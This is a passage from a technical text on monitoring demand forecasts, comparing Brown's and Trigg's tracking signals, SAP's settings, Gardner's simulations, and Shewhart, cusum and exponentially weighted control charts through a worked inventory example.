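When mean demand climbs by one unit a week, the smoothed forecast ends up about five units too low. The expected error grows from 1 to 1.8, 2.4, 3.0 and so on. It levels off at the slope divided by a, or 1/0.2 = 5 units, because with an error that large the forecast also rises by one unit a week. From then on the sum of the errors grows by 5 units every week.

The error from a level shift is therefore largest at the start, while the error from a trend starts small and grows. This matters most in the first weeks, when a trend of this size is hardly visible against a standard deviation of 10.5. The autoregressive model with φ = 0.6 performs worse on a trend because its fixed mean keeps falling further behind. Its error grows by 0.4 units a week without limit, and after a year the forecast is about 21 units too low.

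The errors are easiest to interpret if the model does not adapt, so Castle, Doornik and Hendry (2026), in *A Novel Approach to Forecasting After Large Forecast Errors*, use a fixed linear trend. An outlier then gives one large error, a level shift gives repeated errors of the same size, and a break in the trend gives errors of the same sign that keep growing. The first large error looks the same in all three cases, so Castle and colleagues usually wait for a second. In their simulations, when the trend changed by at least twice the standard deviation of the noise, tests at the 1% level detected the second error more than 90% of the time. In the running example, the trend is only a tenth of the standard deviation, so two weeks of errors would not reveal a change in it.

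### A change in spread

Demand can become more erratic while its mean stays at 100. The forecast then remains unbiased, and the signed errors still average zero, but the prediction intervals are too narrow. Grundy and colleagues show that this kind of change appears in the squared errors. Their first proposition states that the average squared error, measured around any bias the forecast already had, rises by

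increase in the variance of demand + (change in bias)²

If the standard deviation of weekly demand rises from 10 to 15, the variance rises by 125, so the average squared error goes from 111 to 236. It then gradually rises to 250 as the smoothed forecast averages in the noisier data.

Squared errors, like the width of an adaptive interval, cannot separate bias from spread, since a fixed forecast that became 11.2 units too low would raise them by the same 125. They are also a poor way to look for a level shift under exponential smoothing, because the effect fades quickly. The shift adds 225 to the expected squared error in week 21, then 144, 92 and 59 in the following weeks, a fall of 36% a week, compared with 20% a week for the signed error. Squared errors work better for a change in variance, because they stay high for as long as demand is erratic. Grundy and colleagues therefore recommend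 monitoring exponential smoothing for changes in variance, even though it does not leave the constant error that their method needs to detect a shift in the mean.

A system that keeps a running MAD also adapts to a change in spread. The MAD of the errors rises from 8.4 to 12.6. With a smoothing constant of 0.2, the running MAD closes about a fifth of the remaining gap each week, so the intervals widen automatically.

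### Whether a model that corrects itself needs an alarm

An alarm might seem pointless if the forecast recovers by itself. Grundy and colleagues accept this when they set out their condition, saying that nobody would want a signal about a model that has fully adjusted and still performs well.

Nikseresht ran a detector on day-ahead forecasts of electricity demand in PJM's area through 2020. On 5 April it raised an alarm for a fall of 3.89 GW, about 4% of average load, which it dated to 9 March. On 22 June it raised a second alarm for a rise of 4.42 GW, which it dated to 2 June. Shifting the forecasts by these amounts hardly changed their accuracy, because the model already adjusted each forecast using the errors of the previous two weeks. Nikseresht concludes that the alarms are useful mainly for showing operators when demand moved and by how much. But the first alarm came nearly four weeks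 after the fall, too late to prevent the errors of those weeks.

The errors made before the forecast recovers can use up safety stock and raise the chance of running short. In the running example, they sum to 75 units of demand that the forecasts left out. If the buyer orders the forecast each week, those units come out of the safety stock. Exponential smoothing never replaces them, because it returns to the right rate of demand without making up the earlier shortfall. Even if the buyer refills the shelf every week to the upper limit of the 90% interval, the chance of running short is 41% in week 21, 31% in week 22 and 23% in week 23, instead of 5%. Over ten weeks, the buyer would expect to run short 1.7 times instead of 0.5 times.

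Lead times increase the total error. With orders placed four weeks ahead, the forecasts for weeks 21 to 24 were all made before the shift, so the error is 15 units in each of those weeks and starts to fall only in week 25. The total error rises from 75 to 120 units.

*Position* (2026), a critique of pretrained forecasting models, proposes to compare models by their time to recovery, the number of periods after a break until the error is back at its earlier level. If this measure is taken literally, exponential smoothing never recovers. Gardner also points out that, leaving noise aside, its forecasts do not reach the new level in any finite time, so a signal that has stopped raising alarms does not prove that they have caught up. The errors in the early weeks are a stronger argument for alarms, since a remaining expected error of less than one unit makes no practical difference to a buyer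 whose demand varies by 10.

Gardner's stronger reason is that a change in demand requires work beyond correcting the forecast. When demand rises, someone has to place urgent orders, speed up existing ones and warn important customers about delays, and when it falls, someone has to cancel orders before they become excess stock. Gardner considers this work worthwhile for expensive or fast-selling items even when the change is small. For cheap or slow-moving items, reviewing alarms may cost more than it saves, so it is reasonable to let the smoothing catch up on its own unless the change is large.

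## Tracking signals

Between weeks 21 and 24 of the running example, the errors add up to 46 units. That is large for a product whose absolute errors average 8 units, but small for one whose absolute errors average 80. A tracking signal divides the accumulated or smoothed error by the MAD, which puts every product on the same scale. Software can then check thousands of products against a control limit and list those that exceed it.

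Two versions of the tracking signal have lasted, one from Robert G. Brown and one that D. W. Trigg proposed in 1964. According to Gardner's *Exponential smoothing* (2006), Brown's work on exponential smoothing began in 1944 with a US Navy device for tracking submarines and moved on to naval spare parts in the 1950s.

### Brown's signal and Trigg's signal

Let e be the latest one-step error and g the constant that smooths the errors. It need not equal a, the constant that smooths the forecast. Each week the system updates the running MAD, with g as its constant, and two other quantities:

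sum = old sum + e

smoothed error = g × e + (1 − g) × old smoothed error

The signals are then

Brown's signal = sum / MAD

Trigg's signal = smoothed error / MAD

Trigg's signal always lies between −1 and 1. Each past error has the same weight in the smoothed error as in the MAD, but positive and negative errors cancel only in the smoothed error. If all the errors are positive, the signal approaches 1, and if they balance, it stays near zero. Brown's signal has no such limits because its sum gives full weight to every error since the count began.

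The table shows both signals for the six weeks after the jump in the running example, with g = 0.1. The sum and the smoothed error start at zero, and the MAD starts at its normal value of 8.4.

| Week | Error | Sum | Smoothed error | MAD | Brown's signal | Trigg's signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | +21.0 | 21.0 | 2.10 | 9.66 | 2.17 | 0.22 |
| 22 | +7.8 | 28.8 | 2.67 | 9.47 | 3.04 | 0.28 |
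| 23 | +19.2 | 48.0 | 4.32 | 10.45 | 4.59 | 0.41 |
| 24 | −1.6 | 46.4 | 3.73 | 9.56 | 4.85 | 0.39 |
| 25 | +9.7 | 56.1 | 4.33 | 9.58 | 5.86 | 0.45 |
| 26 | +12.8 | 68.9 | 5.17 | 9.90 | 6.96 | 0.52 |

For these constants, Gardner calculated limits of 4.83 for Brown's signal and 0.405 for Trigg's. Brown's signal narrowly exceeds its limit in week 24 and keeps rising. Trigg's exceeds its limit in week 23, falls below it after the small negative error in week 24, and exceeds it again in week 25. A planner who checked the alarm list only in week 24 would see Brown's alarm and miss Trigg's.

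### How far the signals wander when nothing is wrong

A control limit must lie outside the range in which the signal varies by chance when the forecast is in control. For Brown's signal, this range follows from the identity in the previous section, that under exponential smoothing the sum of the errors equals the net change in the forecast divided by a.

Suppose weekly demand is steady and independent with standard deviation s. The forecast then varies around the mean with a standard deviation of s × √(a/(2 − a)). Dividing by a gives the standard deviation of the sum, s/√(a(2 − a)). The one-step errors have a standard deviation of s × √(2/(2 − a)), and for normal errors the MAD is 0.8 times that. When the first is divided by the second, s cancels:

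standard deviation of Brown's signal ≈ 1 / (0.8 × √(2a))

One limit therefore suits both erratic and steady products, but only if they share the same smoothing constant. SAP, whose business software includes a forecasting module, documents a default limit of 4.00 in *Monitoring the Selected Forecast Model*. The table compares that limit with the formula, treating the MAD as fixed at its true value. The last column gives the limits that gave an average of 100 periods between false alarms in Gardner's simulations.

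| Smoothing constant a | Standard deviation of healthy signal | Limit of 4, in standard deviations | Share of weeks beyond 4 | Gardner's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 15% | 6.3 |
| 0.2 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4% | 4.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 1% | 4.1 |

At a = 0.3, the default limit of 4 is almost exactly Gardner's limit, so a product whose forecast is in control would raise a false alarm about once in two years of weekly data. At a = 0.1, the first false alarm would come after only about 20 weeks, by a rough calculation. If a company lets its software choose a smoothing constant for each product but keeps the limit at 4 for all of them, most of its false alarms will come from the products with the smallest constants, which are often the steadiest.

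Trigg's signal depends on both constants. The same kind of calculation gives

standard deviation of Trigg's signal ≈ 1.25 × g / √((2 − g) × (1 − (1 − g)(1 − a)))

With g = 0.1 and a = 0.2, the standard deviation is 0.17, so Gardner's limit of 0.405 is 2.4 standard deviations from zero. *Monitoring and Revising Forecasts*, a set of Baylor University course notes, gives limits of 0.5 for a constant of 0.1 and 0.74 for a constant of 0.2. If the forecast uses the same constant as the signal, both limits are also about 2.4 standard deviations from zero. A planner who changed the constant from 0.1 to 0.2 but kept the limit at 0.5 would unknowingly tighten it to 1.6 standard deviations.

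With both constants at 0.3, a limit of 2.4 standard deviations would be about 0.97. The normal approximation is crude so close to the ceiling of 1, but a signal that reaches 0.9 by chance still has almost no room left to show a change.

Brown's signal also assumes that the forecast follows demand. If the forecast is fixed at 100, each error is independent of the others, and the sum of errors tends to move further from zero over time even when 100 is exactly right. After n weeks the signal has a standard deviation of about 1.25 × √n, or about 4 after ten weeks. No fixed limit can work for long on such a forecast unless someone resets the sum regularly. *An analysis of a widely used version of the CUSUM tracking signal* (Ravi, 2014) examines independent normal errors, with a plain average of the absolute errors in place of the smoothed MAD. In that version the signal can never exceed the number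 of weeks in the sum, so a limit of 4 can't raise an alarm in the first four weeks, however bad the forecast.

A signal beyond its limit indicates a biased forecast even when demand has not changed. In the running example, Brown's limit of 4.83 corresponds to a sum of errors of about 41 units, so the forecast has risen by 0.2 × 41, or about 8 units, to 108. If mean demand is still 100, a run of high weeks has pushed the forecast 8 units too high. *Using false alarms to improve forecast accuracy* (1991) makes the general point that a false alarm correctly shows that the forecast is biased at that moment, and that the bias tends to persist for some time.

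A positive signal does not reliably indicate which way to adjust the forecast. If mean demand really has moved to 115, the same signal with the same forecast of 108 means that the forecast is 7 units too low. A planner who raises the forecast after every positive alarm will make the forecast worse when the alarm is false.

### How SAP uses the signals

SAP's retail documentation describes the basic form of Brown's signal. The system adds up the errors, smooths the MAD with its own constant and compares the ratio of the error total to the MAD with a limit stored in each product's master record. When the signal passes the limit, the planner receives a message that the forecast model needs checking. The system resets the error total to zero and the MAD to its initial value when the model changes or is reinitialised.

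Planners can also let the software respond. SAP's *Forecast Parameters* describes an automatic reset that clears the forecast model when the signal passes the limit and selects a new one at the next forecast run. With this option on, the limit determines how often the system replaces a product's model, so at a = 0.1 the default limit of 4 would cause it to replace good models several times a year.

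SAP's planning system for service parts uses Trigg's signal. According to SAP's *Trigg’s Tracking Signal*, the planner sets the smoothing constant, the threshold and two whole numbers, x and y. The system records that another model may be better only when the signal has passed the threshold x times in y periods, and it checks some stability rules before choosing one automatically. In the running example, with x = 3, the alarm that first sounded in week 23 would not have counted until week 26.

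Three high values in a row are weaker confirmation than they appear, because each week's signal carries over most of the previous week's smoothed error and MAD. One unusual fortnight can keep the signal above the threshold for several weeks.

The same system also runs a cruder check called tripping. SAP's *Tripping* describes a counter and a band of k standard deviations either side of the forecast. Each outcome above the band adds one to the counter, each outcome below subtracts one, and any outcome inside resets it to zero. When the counter reaches a set limit, the system restarts the model from recent history. SAP's example is a product whose sales rise from 10 to 500 a month after a change in the law, where every month would fall above the band. The check works much less well on the running example. Even with k = 1, only the errors of weeks 21, 23 and 26 fall outside the band, and because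 no two of these weeks are consecutive, the counter never gets past one.

SAP's *Automatic Model Evaluation* describes tripping as a check for systematic errors and Trigg's signal as a check for non-systematic ones, such as a forecast that is much too high in May and much too low in June. This is puzzling, because such errors cancel in the smoothed error and Trigg's signal ignores them. If equal errors kept alternating in sign, a signal with g = 0.2 would settle at 0.11 either side of zero, far below any sensible threshold. SAP's formula for the starting value keeps the signs of the errors, so the signal does detect errors that are mostly in one direction.

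By 2006, researchers had largely stopped writing about tracking signals. Gardner left them out of his review of exponential smoothing that year because the subject had "disappeared from the literature" since 1985. A few papers followed. *Incorporating a tracking signal into a state space model* (Snyder and Koehler, 2009) builds the monitoring statistic into the smoothing equations so that the forecast adapts without an alarm. Tracking signals are still used in practice. An SAP support note that covers S/4HANA still lists the tracking limit and the automatic reset among the keywords for the material forecast.

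### Gardner's simulations

In 1985, Gardner compared the two signals on simulated demand. For each setting he generated 1,000 series with a constant mean and spread and forecast them by exponential smoothing. He set the first forecast and the MAD to their correct values, and the sum and the smoothed error to zero. After running the signals for 20 periods without checking them, he raised the mean in period 21 by 0 to 3 standard deviations of demand, in steps of 0.5, and counted the periods until each signal passed its limit.

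To make the comparison fair, he first searched for limits that gave each signal an average run length of about 100 periods when the mean did not move. That took a different limit for each pair of constants. He tried 0.05 and 0.1 for the errors (g) and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the forecast (a). These are the average delays with g = 0.1:

| Shift, in standard deviations | Brown, a = 0.1 | Trigg, a = 0.1 | Brown, a = 0.2 | Trigg, a = 0.2 | Brown, a = 0.3 | Trigg, a = 0.3 |
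|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.1 | 56.9 | 20.2 | 76.0 | 23.7 | 78.8 |
| 1.0 | 8.4 | 12.7 | 8.0 | 27.1 | 8.1 | 40.6 |
| 1.5 | 5.9 | 5.3 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 4.8 | 14.7 |
| 2.0 | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.8 | 3.7 | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| 3.0 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.2 |

Brown's signal detects small shifts much faster than Trigg's. With both constants at 0.1, Brown's signal took 18 periods to detect a jump of half a standard deviation, while Trigg's took 57. For a jump of three standard deviations, Trigg's signal was slightly faster, taking 2.7 periods compared with 3.6 for Brown's.

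The running example corresponds to the row for 1.5 and the columns for a = 0.2, with average delays of 5.0 and 7.5 weeks. The standard errors that Gardner reports imply that the delay had a standard deviation of about 2 periods for Brown's signal and about 21 for Trigg's. Trigg's signal must have detected the shift within a few weeks in most series, but in a few it must have missed the shift and raised no alarm until a chance one many months later.

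The average errors after a jump in demand show why the smoothed-error signal can miss it. After a jump of 15 units, the smoothed error rises for six weeks to an average of 4.0 units, then falls as the forecast catches up. The MAD also rises, to nearly 10, so the signal peaks at about 0.42, just above its limit of 0.405. A couple of low weeks at the wrong time are enough to keep it below the limit. After a jump of 5 units, the signal peaks at only about 0.16. But the sum of the errors settles at 25 units after a 5-unit jump, so Brown's signal varies around 3.0 instead of zero, and ordinary variation soon carries it past its limit of 4.83.

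Gardner gives the chance that an alarm is false as 1% to 3%. This is actually the chance that the signal lies beyond its limit in any one period when the forecast is in control. The range agrees with the formulas above, by which all his limits are between 2.2 and 2.5 standard deviations. The share of alarms that are false also depends on how often demand changes. If a product's mean demand changed once in ten years, nearly every alarm would be false.

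He found that running the signals for up to 100 periods before the shift, instead of 20, changed the average delays by no more than about a tenth of a period. In 10 to 26 of the 1,000 series, the signal was already over the limit when checking began, and leaving these out made almost no difference.

The simulations cover only sudden jumps. If mean demand instead climbs by one unit a week, the expected errors suggest that Brown's signal has a similar advantage. Its average passes 4.83 after about 13 weeks, while the average of Trigg's signal passes 0.405 after about 18. Neither signal is meant to catch a change in spread, because the running MAD soon adjusts to it.

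Gardner recommends Brown's signal for expensive or fast-selling items. For cheap or slow-moving items, he recommends Trigg's signal, which responds quickly only to large changes. He expects both to need a manual reset after outliers, and Brown's to need one more often because of its long memory.

In the running example, the opposite seems to hold for a single freak error. With the constants in the table, one error trips Trigg's signal if it exceeds about 51 units, but trips Brown's only if it exceeds about 71. A clerk's mistake that produces an error of 60 units would set off Trigg's signal but not Brown's. Brown's cumulative sum then shrinks by itself as the forecast drifts back. But the mistake inflates the MAD in both signals, so a real shift would be harder to detect for some weeks afterwards.

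### Why McClain preferred the smoothed signal

Three years later, in *Dominant tracking signals* (1988), McClain reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the smoothed-error signal did substantially better than the unweighted sum under new performance criteria. McClain also argued that the older measures were inadequate, so published control limits could give false alarm rates quite different from those stated.

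The choice of constants accounts for some of the disagreement in this literature. Most early comparisons, including Golder and Settle's in 1976, used the same constant for the forecast and the signal. Gardner (1983), in *Automatic monitoring of forecast errors*, did so too, and recommended the smoothed signal when that constant is 0.1 and the simple sum when it is higher, because the smoothed signal "deteriorates badly". The ceiling described above would explain the deterioration, since at 0.3 the limit has to sit close to 1. McKenzie had already shown in 1978 that the smoothed signal improves when its own constant is smaller than the forecast's. (Anyone who works from that paper should use the corrected variance formula in Silver and McKenzie (1980), *Corrigenda*.)

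Gardner's 1985 figures support McKenzie. With a = 0.2, Trigg's smoothed signal took 27.1 periods to detect a shift of one standard deviation when g was 0.1, and 13.6 when g was 0.05. With a = 0.1 and g = 0.05, Trigg's and Brown's signals took about equally long to detect that shift (8.0 and 7.8 periods), and Trigg's was slightly faster for any larger shift.

This is because the two signals are the ends of one range, and they differ in how quickly old errors lose weight. As g gets smaller, the smoothed error becomes g times a sum in which old errors lose weight very slowly. McClain found that a better choice of smoothing constants substantially improved both common signals. A sum that discounts old errors slowly could plausibly do best, since it keeps most of the plain sum's sensitivity to small shifts but gives little weight to errors from years ago. Simulations that always start the sum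 at zero with a correct forecast would never show the benefit of discounting old errors.

In *Renewal-Theoretic Considerations in Evaluation of Forecast Monitoring Schemes*, Sweet and Wilson (1989) note that studies usually report either the average run length or the probability that a signal triggers within a set number of periods, and that forecasters don't agree on how to define a run. The choice of measure matters most for a signal like Trigg's, which usually responds quickly but sometimes misses an error. A few runs of 100 periods greatly increase its average run length but barely change its probability of triggering within eight periods.

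*The performance of tracking signals and control charts in process monitoring* used both measures to test jumps in demand that was correlated from week to week, and its results differed again. At every size of jump, a plain chart that checks each error separately was more likely to detect the jump early than either tracking signal. This makes sense because, under exponential smoothing, the first error after a jump is the largest on average, and a signal that has to accumulate evidence doesn't make full use of it.

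For a buyer, a signal's delay matters only because of what it costs. In *Tracking Signals in Inventory Control-Systems*, Alstrom and Madsen (1996) compared three signals by the holding, ordering and shortage costs of using them. A signal with a longer average delay could well be cheaper if it prevents unnecessary orders.

### Starting a signal

Both signals need starting values, and Gardner's simulations used perfect ones. A company that starts monitoring a new product has to guess.

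An error in the first forecast stays in Brown's signal. If the first forecast was 95 and mean demand is 100, the sum of errors settles around 5/0.2 = 25 units instead of zero. The signal then varies around 3.0 and is beyond a limit of 4.83 in about 18% of weeks, compared with 1.5% after a correct start. A published limit can therefore give a false alarm rate far from the published one.

Resetting the sum can bring the same problem back. Suppose a false alarm occurs when the forecast has reached 108 by chance, and the planner resets the sum to zero but doesn't change the forecast. As the forecast drifts back towards 100, the sum moves towards −8/0.2 = −40 units. The chance of a second false alarm, in the opposite direction, is then about even. SAP partly avoids this by resetting the error total when it also restarts the model.

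If the initial MAD is half its true value, the tracking signal starts at twice its correct size and stays too large until the MAD catches up. Half the gap closes in about seven weeks with g = 0.1 and about 14 with g = 0.05, which is why Gardner warns against very small constants. Because the MAD is the denominator, a low estimate causes false alarms and a high one delays detection. Gardner reverses these effects, but he is right that a low MAD leaves too little safety stock.

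Trigg's signal has its own start-up fault. To avoid choosing starting values, programmers often start the smoothed error at the first error and the MAD at its absolute value. The signal then starts at exactly 1 or −1 and stays there until an error of the opposite sign arrives. Katz points out that after every reset, any three errors of the same sign trigger it, whatever their size. Errors of +0.5, +1 and +0.2 would be enough.

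The five healthy weeks in the first table of the running example show how long the effect lasts. With g = 0.2, the signal takes these values:

| Week | Error | Seeded with the first error | Started at zero, with a MAD of 8.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +8.0 | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| 2 | −6.6 | 0.66 | −0.01 |
| 3 | +11.7 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| 4 | −5.6 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 5 | +1.5 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

Nothing is wrong with this product, and its errors alternate in sign for the first four weeks. Yet the seeded signal is still above Baylor University's limit of 0.74 in week 3. Katz's monitor made its first check after three errors and used limits between 0.4 and 0.6, so it would have raised a false alarm at that check. With exponential smoothing at a = 0.2, the first three errors have the same sign in about one in five starts where nothing is wrong, and records like this one add to the false alarms. Each alarm led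 to a new model search and another reset, so the problem kept recurring. Katz gives this as the reason that searching for a new model when the signal raised an alarm worked no better than searching on a fixed schedule.

SAP's version for service parts can have a milder form of the fault. It starts both quantities from a weighted combination of three earlier errors, so if all three have the same sign, the signal again begins at 1 or −1.

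The planner can avoid this by starting the smoothed error at zero and taking the first MAD from the model's errors on held-out data, as in the last column. If there are no such errors, the planner can seed the signal with the first error and ignore the signal until that error has lost most of its weight. The weight falls below 10% after 12 errors with g = 0.2 and after 23 with g = 0.1, so a product forecast weekly would go unmonitored for three to five months.

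## Control charts, cumulative sums and changepoint tests

The MAD in a tracking signal's denominator changes with the errors, so a run of large errors raises both the numerator and the denominator. Control charts, which manufacturers have used since the 1920s, avoid this by using fixed limits. The analyst estimates the normal spread of the errors in a trial period, sets the limits from it and leaves them unchanged as new errors arrive.

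### One error at a time

Walter Shewhart devised the oldest control chart at Bell Laboratories. The planner plots each one-step forecast error in order and draws limits three standard deviations above and below zero. In the running example the standard deviation is 10.5, so the limits are about ±32. When nothing is wrong, an error falls outside them in 0.27% of weeks, or about once in 370 weeks. This rate depends on a good estimate of the standard deviation. An estimate from 20 errors is typically off by 16%, and if it is 16% too low, false alarms occur about once in 85 weeks.

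The chart would probably miss the jump in week 21. The expected error that week is +15, and the chance that the actual error exceeds 32 is about 6%. As the smoothed forecast catches up, that chance falls to 3% in week 22 and 2% in week 23. Over the first ten weeks, the chance adds up to about 14%.

Narrower limits of ±27 would give a false alarm about once in 100 weeks, the rate Gardner used for his tracking signals. The chance of an alarm is then 12% in week 21 and 31% within ten weeks. By a rough calculation, Brown's signal has about a 6% chance of giving an alarm in week 21, but its chance is higher than the chart's by about the third week.

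Analysts often add rules for runs. In the best-known set, from a 1956 handbook by the Western Electric Company, an alarm also sounds if

- two of three successive points lie more than two standard deviations from the centre on the same side,
- four of five lie more than one standard deviation away on the same side, or
- eight in a row fall on the same side of the centre line.

The six errors from week 21 (+21.0, +7.8, +19.2, −1.6, +9.7 and +12.8) break none of these rules. The first is just inside two standard deviations, only three exceed one standard deviation, and the small negative error in week 24 ends the run of positive errors. Using all four rules together also shortens the average gap between false alarms from 370 periods to about 92 when errors are independent.

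Some sets of rules include one for trends, such as six points that each rise above the last. It helps little here because when demand starts to climb by one unit a week, the expected error of the smoothed forecast rises by at most one unit a week, and the ordinary variation of 10.5 hides that.

### Keeping, refitting or replacing a model

After a chart raises an alarm, the forecaster still has to decide how to respond. In *Monitoring Forecast Models Using Control Charts*, Joseph Katz (2020) used the traditional rules and custom ones on forecast errors to decide whether to keep, adjust, refit or replace a model.

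In *Governing Forecasts Over Time*, a Purdue University course text, Zhu links the same three choices to patterns in the errors. If the errors scatter around zero with their usual spread, the analyst keeps the model. If the model's logic still seems valid but recent errors have moved to a new level, refitting may be enough. Drifting errors, a widening spread or new dependence between errors suggest that the form of the model is wrong.

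The last two cases are rarely distinguishable in the first weeks of a chart, because a jump in demand and new growth both begin as a run of positive errors. Refitting corrects the forecast after a jump but not when there is new growth. Zhu describes a similarly ambiguous period in 2007 and early 2008, when lenders adjusted the default rates in their models but kept assumptions that later failed.

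*Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* makes the more basic objection that a control chart shows whether an error is surprising, when the planner needs to know whether acting on it is worthwhile. Three-standard-deviation limits treat a cheap washer and an expensive pump alike, although a month of biased forecasts matters far more for the pump.

### Page's cumulative sum

Brown's signal adds up every error in full. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed a cumulative sum, or cusum, that subtracts a small allowance from each error and restarts at zero whenever the evidence runs out. *Nonparametric robust monitoring of time series panel data* (2020) gives the two-sided form for residuals. With e for the latest error, K for the allowance and H for the decision limit, the two sums are

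high sum = max(0, old high sum + e − K)

low sum = min(0, old low sum + e + K)

An alarm sounds when the high sum exceeds H or the low sum falls below −H.

The allowance comes from comparing two explanations of the errors. Suppose the errors are normal with standard deviation s, and the planner wants to detect a bias of d. The logarithm of how much more probable an error e is with the bias than without it is

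(d/s²) × (e − d/2)

An error above d/2 is therefore evidence for the bias, and one below it is evidence against. Adding up e − d/2 accumulates that evidence, so K should be half the bias the planner wants to detect. *A Bayesian decision approach to model monitoring and cusums* describes a one-sided cusum as essentially a series of these sequential tests, each starting when the last one ends.

The decision limit, H, sets the balance between false alarms and delay. The SAS documentation for cusum charts describes choosing H and K from tables of average run lengths, so that the average run before an alarm is long when the process is on target and short after a shift of the chosen size. A common choice is K at half a standard deviation and H at four or five standard deviations. With H at four, independent errors give a false alarm about every 168 periods on average.

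In the running example, these settings make K about 5.3 and H about 42. Both sums in the table start at zero in week 21. The last two columns show the same chart applied to a fixed forecast of 100, for which K is 5 and H is 40.

| Week | Error, smoothed forecast | High sum (limit 42) | Error, fixed forecast | High sum (limit 40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | +21.0 | 15.7 | +21 | 16 |
| 22 | +7.8 | 18.2 | +12 | 23 |
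| 23 | +19.2 | 32.1 | +25 | 43 |
| 24 | −1.6 | 25.2 | +8 | 46 |
| 25 | +9.7 | 29.6 | +19 | 60 |
| 26 | +12.8 | 37.1 | +24 | 79 |

The fixed forecast triggers the alarm in week 23. The smoothed forecast has not triggered it by week 26, and on average never would. From week 26 the expected error is smaller than the allowance, so the average high sum peaks at a value of about 24 and then declines. The allowance guards against false alarms when a forecast is sound, but it also discards the small errors that a self-correcting forecast makes after a shift. Brown's signal, which has no allowance, passed its limit in week 24.

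Page's cumulative sum is better than Brown's for a forecast that does not adapt, because Page's keeps returning to zero while the forecast is right and Brown's does not. If Page's chart and Shewhart's are both set to give a false alarm every 370 periods, Page's takes about 5.4 periods to detect a lasting bias of 1.5 standard deviations, and Shewhart's takes about 15.

A planner who uses smoothing can adapt to a change in demand and still detect it by keeping a frozen copy of the old forecast and charting its errors alongside those of the live one. *The Premise Is the Problem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) supports this for large pretrained models. The study added a filter that corrected each model's forecasts using its latest errors. The filter adapted to a sustained change within one forecast length, while the uncorrected model's errors stayed high and could still be used to detect the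 change.

A frozen forecast must be nearly right when it is set. If the planner sets it at the average of 20 weeks, it will typically be off by about 2.2 units, and that error alone cuts the average time between false alarms from 168 weeks to about 86. The frozen forecast will also keep raising alarms about a change that the live forecast has already adjusted to, so the planner has to reset it after each real shift.

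### Dating the change

Some software plots the plain sum of the errors, lays a V-shaped mask over it with its origin at the latest point and its arms extending backwards, and raises an alarm if any earlier point falls outside the arms. According to the documentation for JMP, a statistics package, a shift in the mean appears as a change in the slope of the plot, and the bend marks when the shift happened. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter, has an example in which the sums stay near zero for seven samples and climb from the eighth, where the mean increased. In the table, the high sum was last at zero just before week 21, so the change probably began then.

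When the errors come from exponential smoothing, the slope of the cumulative sum is misleading. After a shift in demand, the sum levels off once the forecast has caught up, as if the shift had reversed.

A cusum chart can also start with its sum above zero. iTeh Standards' *Control charts*, a summary of the international standard on cusum charts, lists this "fast initial response" version among its schemes. The usual head start is half the decision limit. If the sum for the smoothed forecast started at 21 in week 21, it would reach 53 in week 23 and raise the alarm. The head start helps after a reset, when a planner doesn't know whether the repair worked. If it did, the sum usually falls back to zero within a few weeks.

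### The exponentially weighted chart

A third chart plots the smoothed error, the numerator of Trigg's signal, against fixed limits. If the errors are independent with standard deviation s, the smoothed error's long-run standard deviation is s × √(g/(2 − g)). With g = 0.1 and s = 10.5, that is 2.4 units. Limits at 2.7 times this, a typical choice, are ±6.5. In the six weeks from week 21 the smoothed error never exceeds 5.2, so the chart raises no alarm.

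But the slight negative correlation between the errors of an exponentially smoothed forecast, which can be ignored in a chart of single errors, matters in a chart of smoothed errors. The correlation is −0.08 between errors two weeks apart, −0.064 between errors three weeks apart, and so on, and a chart that averages many weeks picks up all of these. The standard deviation of the smoothed error is therefore 1.4 units, not the 2.4 given by the textbook formula. Limits at 2.7 times the correct figure are ±3.9, and the smoothed error crosses them in week 23, when it is 4.3. Limits based on the textbook formula would cause almost no false alarms, but they would also miss most real problems.

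### What Harrison and Davies added for sales forecasts

Harrison and Davies, two of the first people to write about cusums for sales, distinguished two purposes in *The Use of Cumulative Sum (Cusum) Techniques* (1964). A cusum can detect changes in the pattern of customer demand, which suits products with reasonably steady demand. It can also detect when the forecasting system is no longer adequate, which suits products whose demand changes more often.

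In the running example, the first purpose calls for a cusum of demand minus 100 and the second for a cusum of forecast errors. The table above has both, since the errors of a fixed forecast of 100 are demand minus 100. If this product's level moved by 15 units every few months, the first chart would raise an alarm each time, even when smoothing adjusted well enough. The second would raise an alarm only if the forecasting system repeatedly failed to keep up. *Determining when to update the weights in combined forecasts for product demand* (2004) later applied the second kind of chart to a forecast that blends several others, to decide when to change the blend.

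Harrison and Davies also studied how to tell a change in trend from a change in level when re-estimating a forecasting system's parameters. The two call for different repairs, and with exponential smoothing they can produce similar sums. These are the average sums of the errors after a jump of 15 units and after demand starts to climb by one unit a week:

| Weeks since the change | Jump of 15 units | Climb of 1 unit a week |
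|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50 | 12 |
| 10 | 67 | 32 |
| 20 | 74 | 80 |
| 30 | 75 | 130 |

After 20 weeks the error totals for a jump and a climb are almost equal, but the total for the jump has been nearly flat for ten weeks, while the total for the climb is still rising by 5 units a week. Over weeks 11 to 20 the errors add up to about 7 units after a jump and 48 after a climb. The standard deviation of a ten-week sum is about 22, so even then the planner would sometimes mistake one for the other.

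Finally, they simplified the scheme so that a computer could run it routinely. With a mask, the user has to compare the last error, the sum of the last two, the sum of the last three and so on with limits that widen each time, which in 1964 was a lot of arithmetic for every product. Page's two running sums give the same result. The high sum always equals the largest of these backward sums after subtracting one allowance for each week in the sum, or zero if they are all negative. The program therefore stores only two numbers per product.

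### When errors are not independent

The standard limits assume that errors are independent, but errors in forecasts for several weeks ahead are correlated even when the model is perfect. Suppose the planner knows that mean demand is 100 a week and every week forecasts the total for the next four weeks as 400. The errors have a standard deviation of 20. This week's error and next week's share three of their four weeks, so their correlation is 0.75. The correlation is 0.5 for errors two weeks apart, 0.25 for errors three weeks apart and zero after that. For forecasts of a total over h weeks, errors k weeks apart have a correlation of (h − k)/h, for k up to h.

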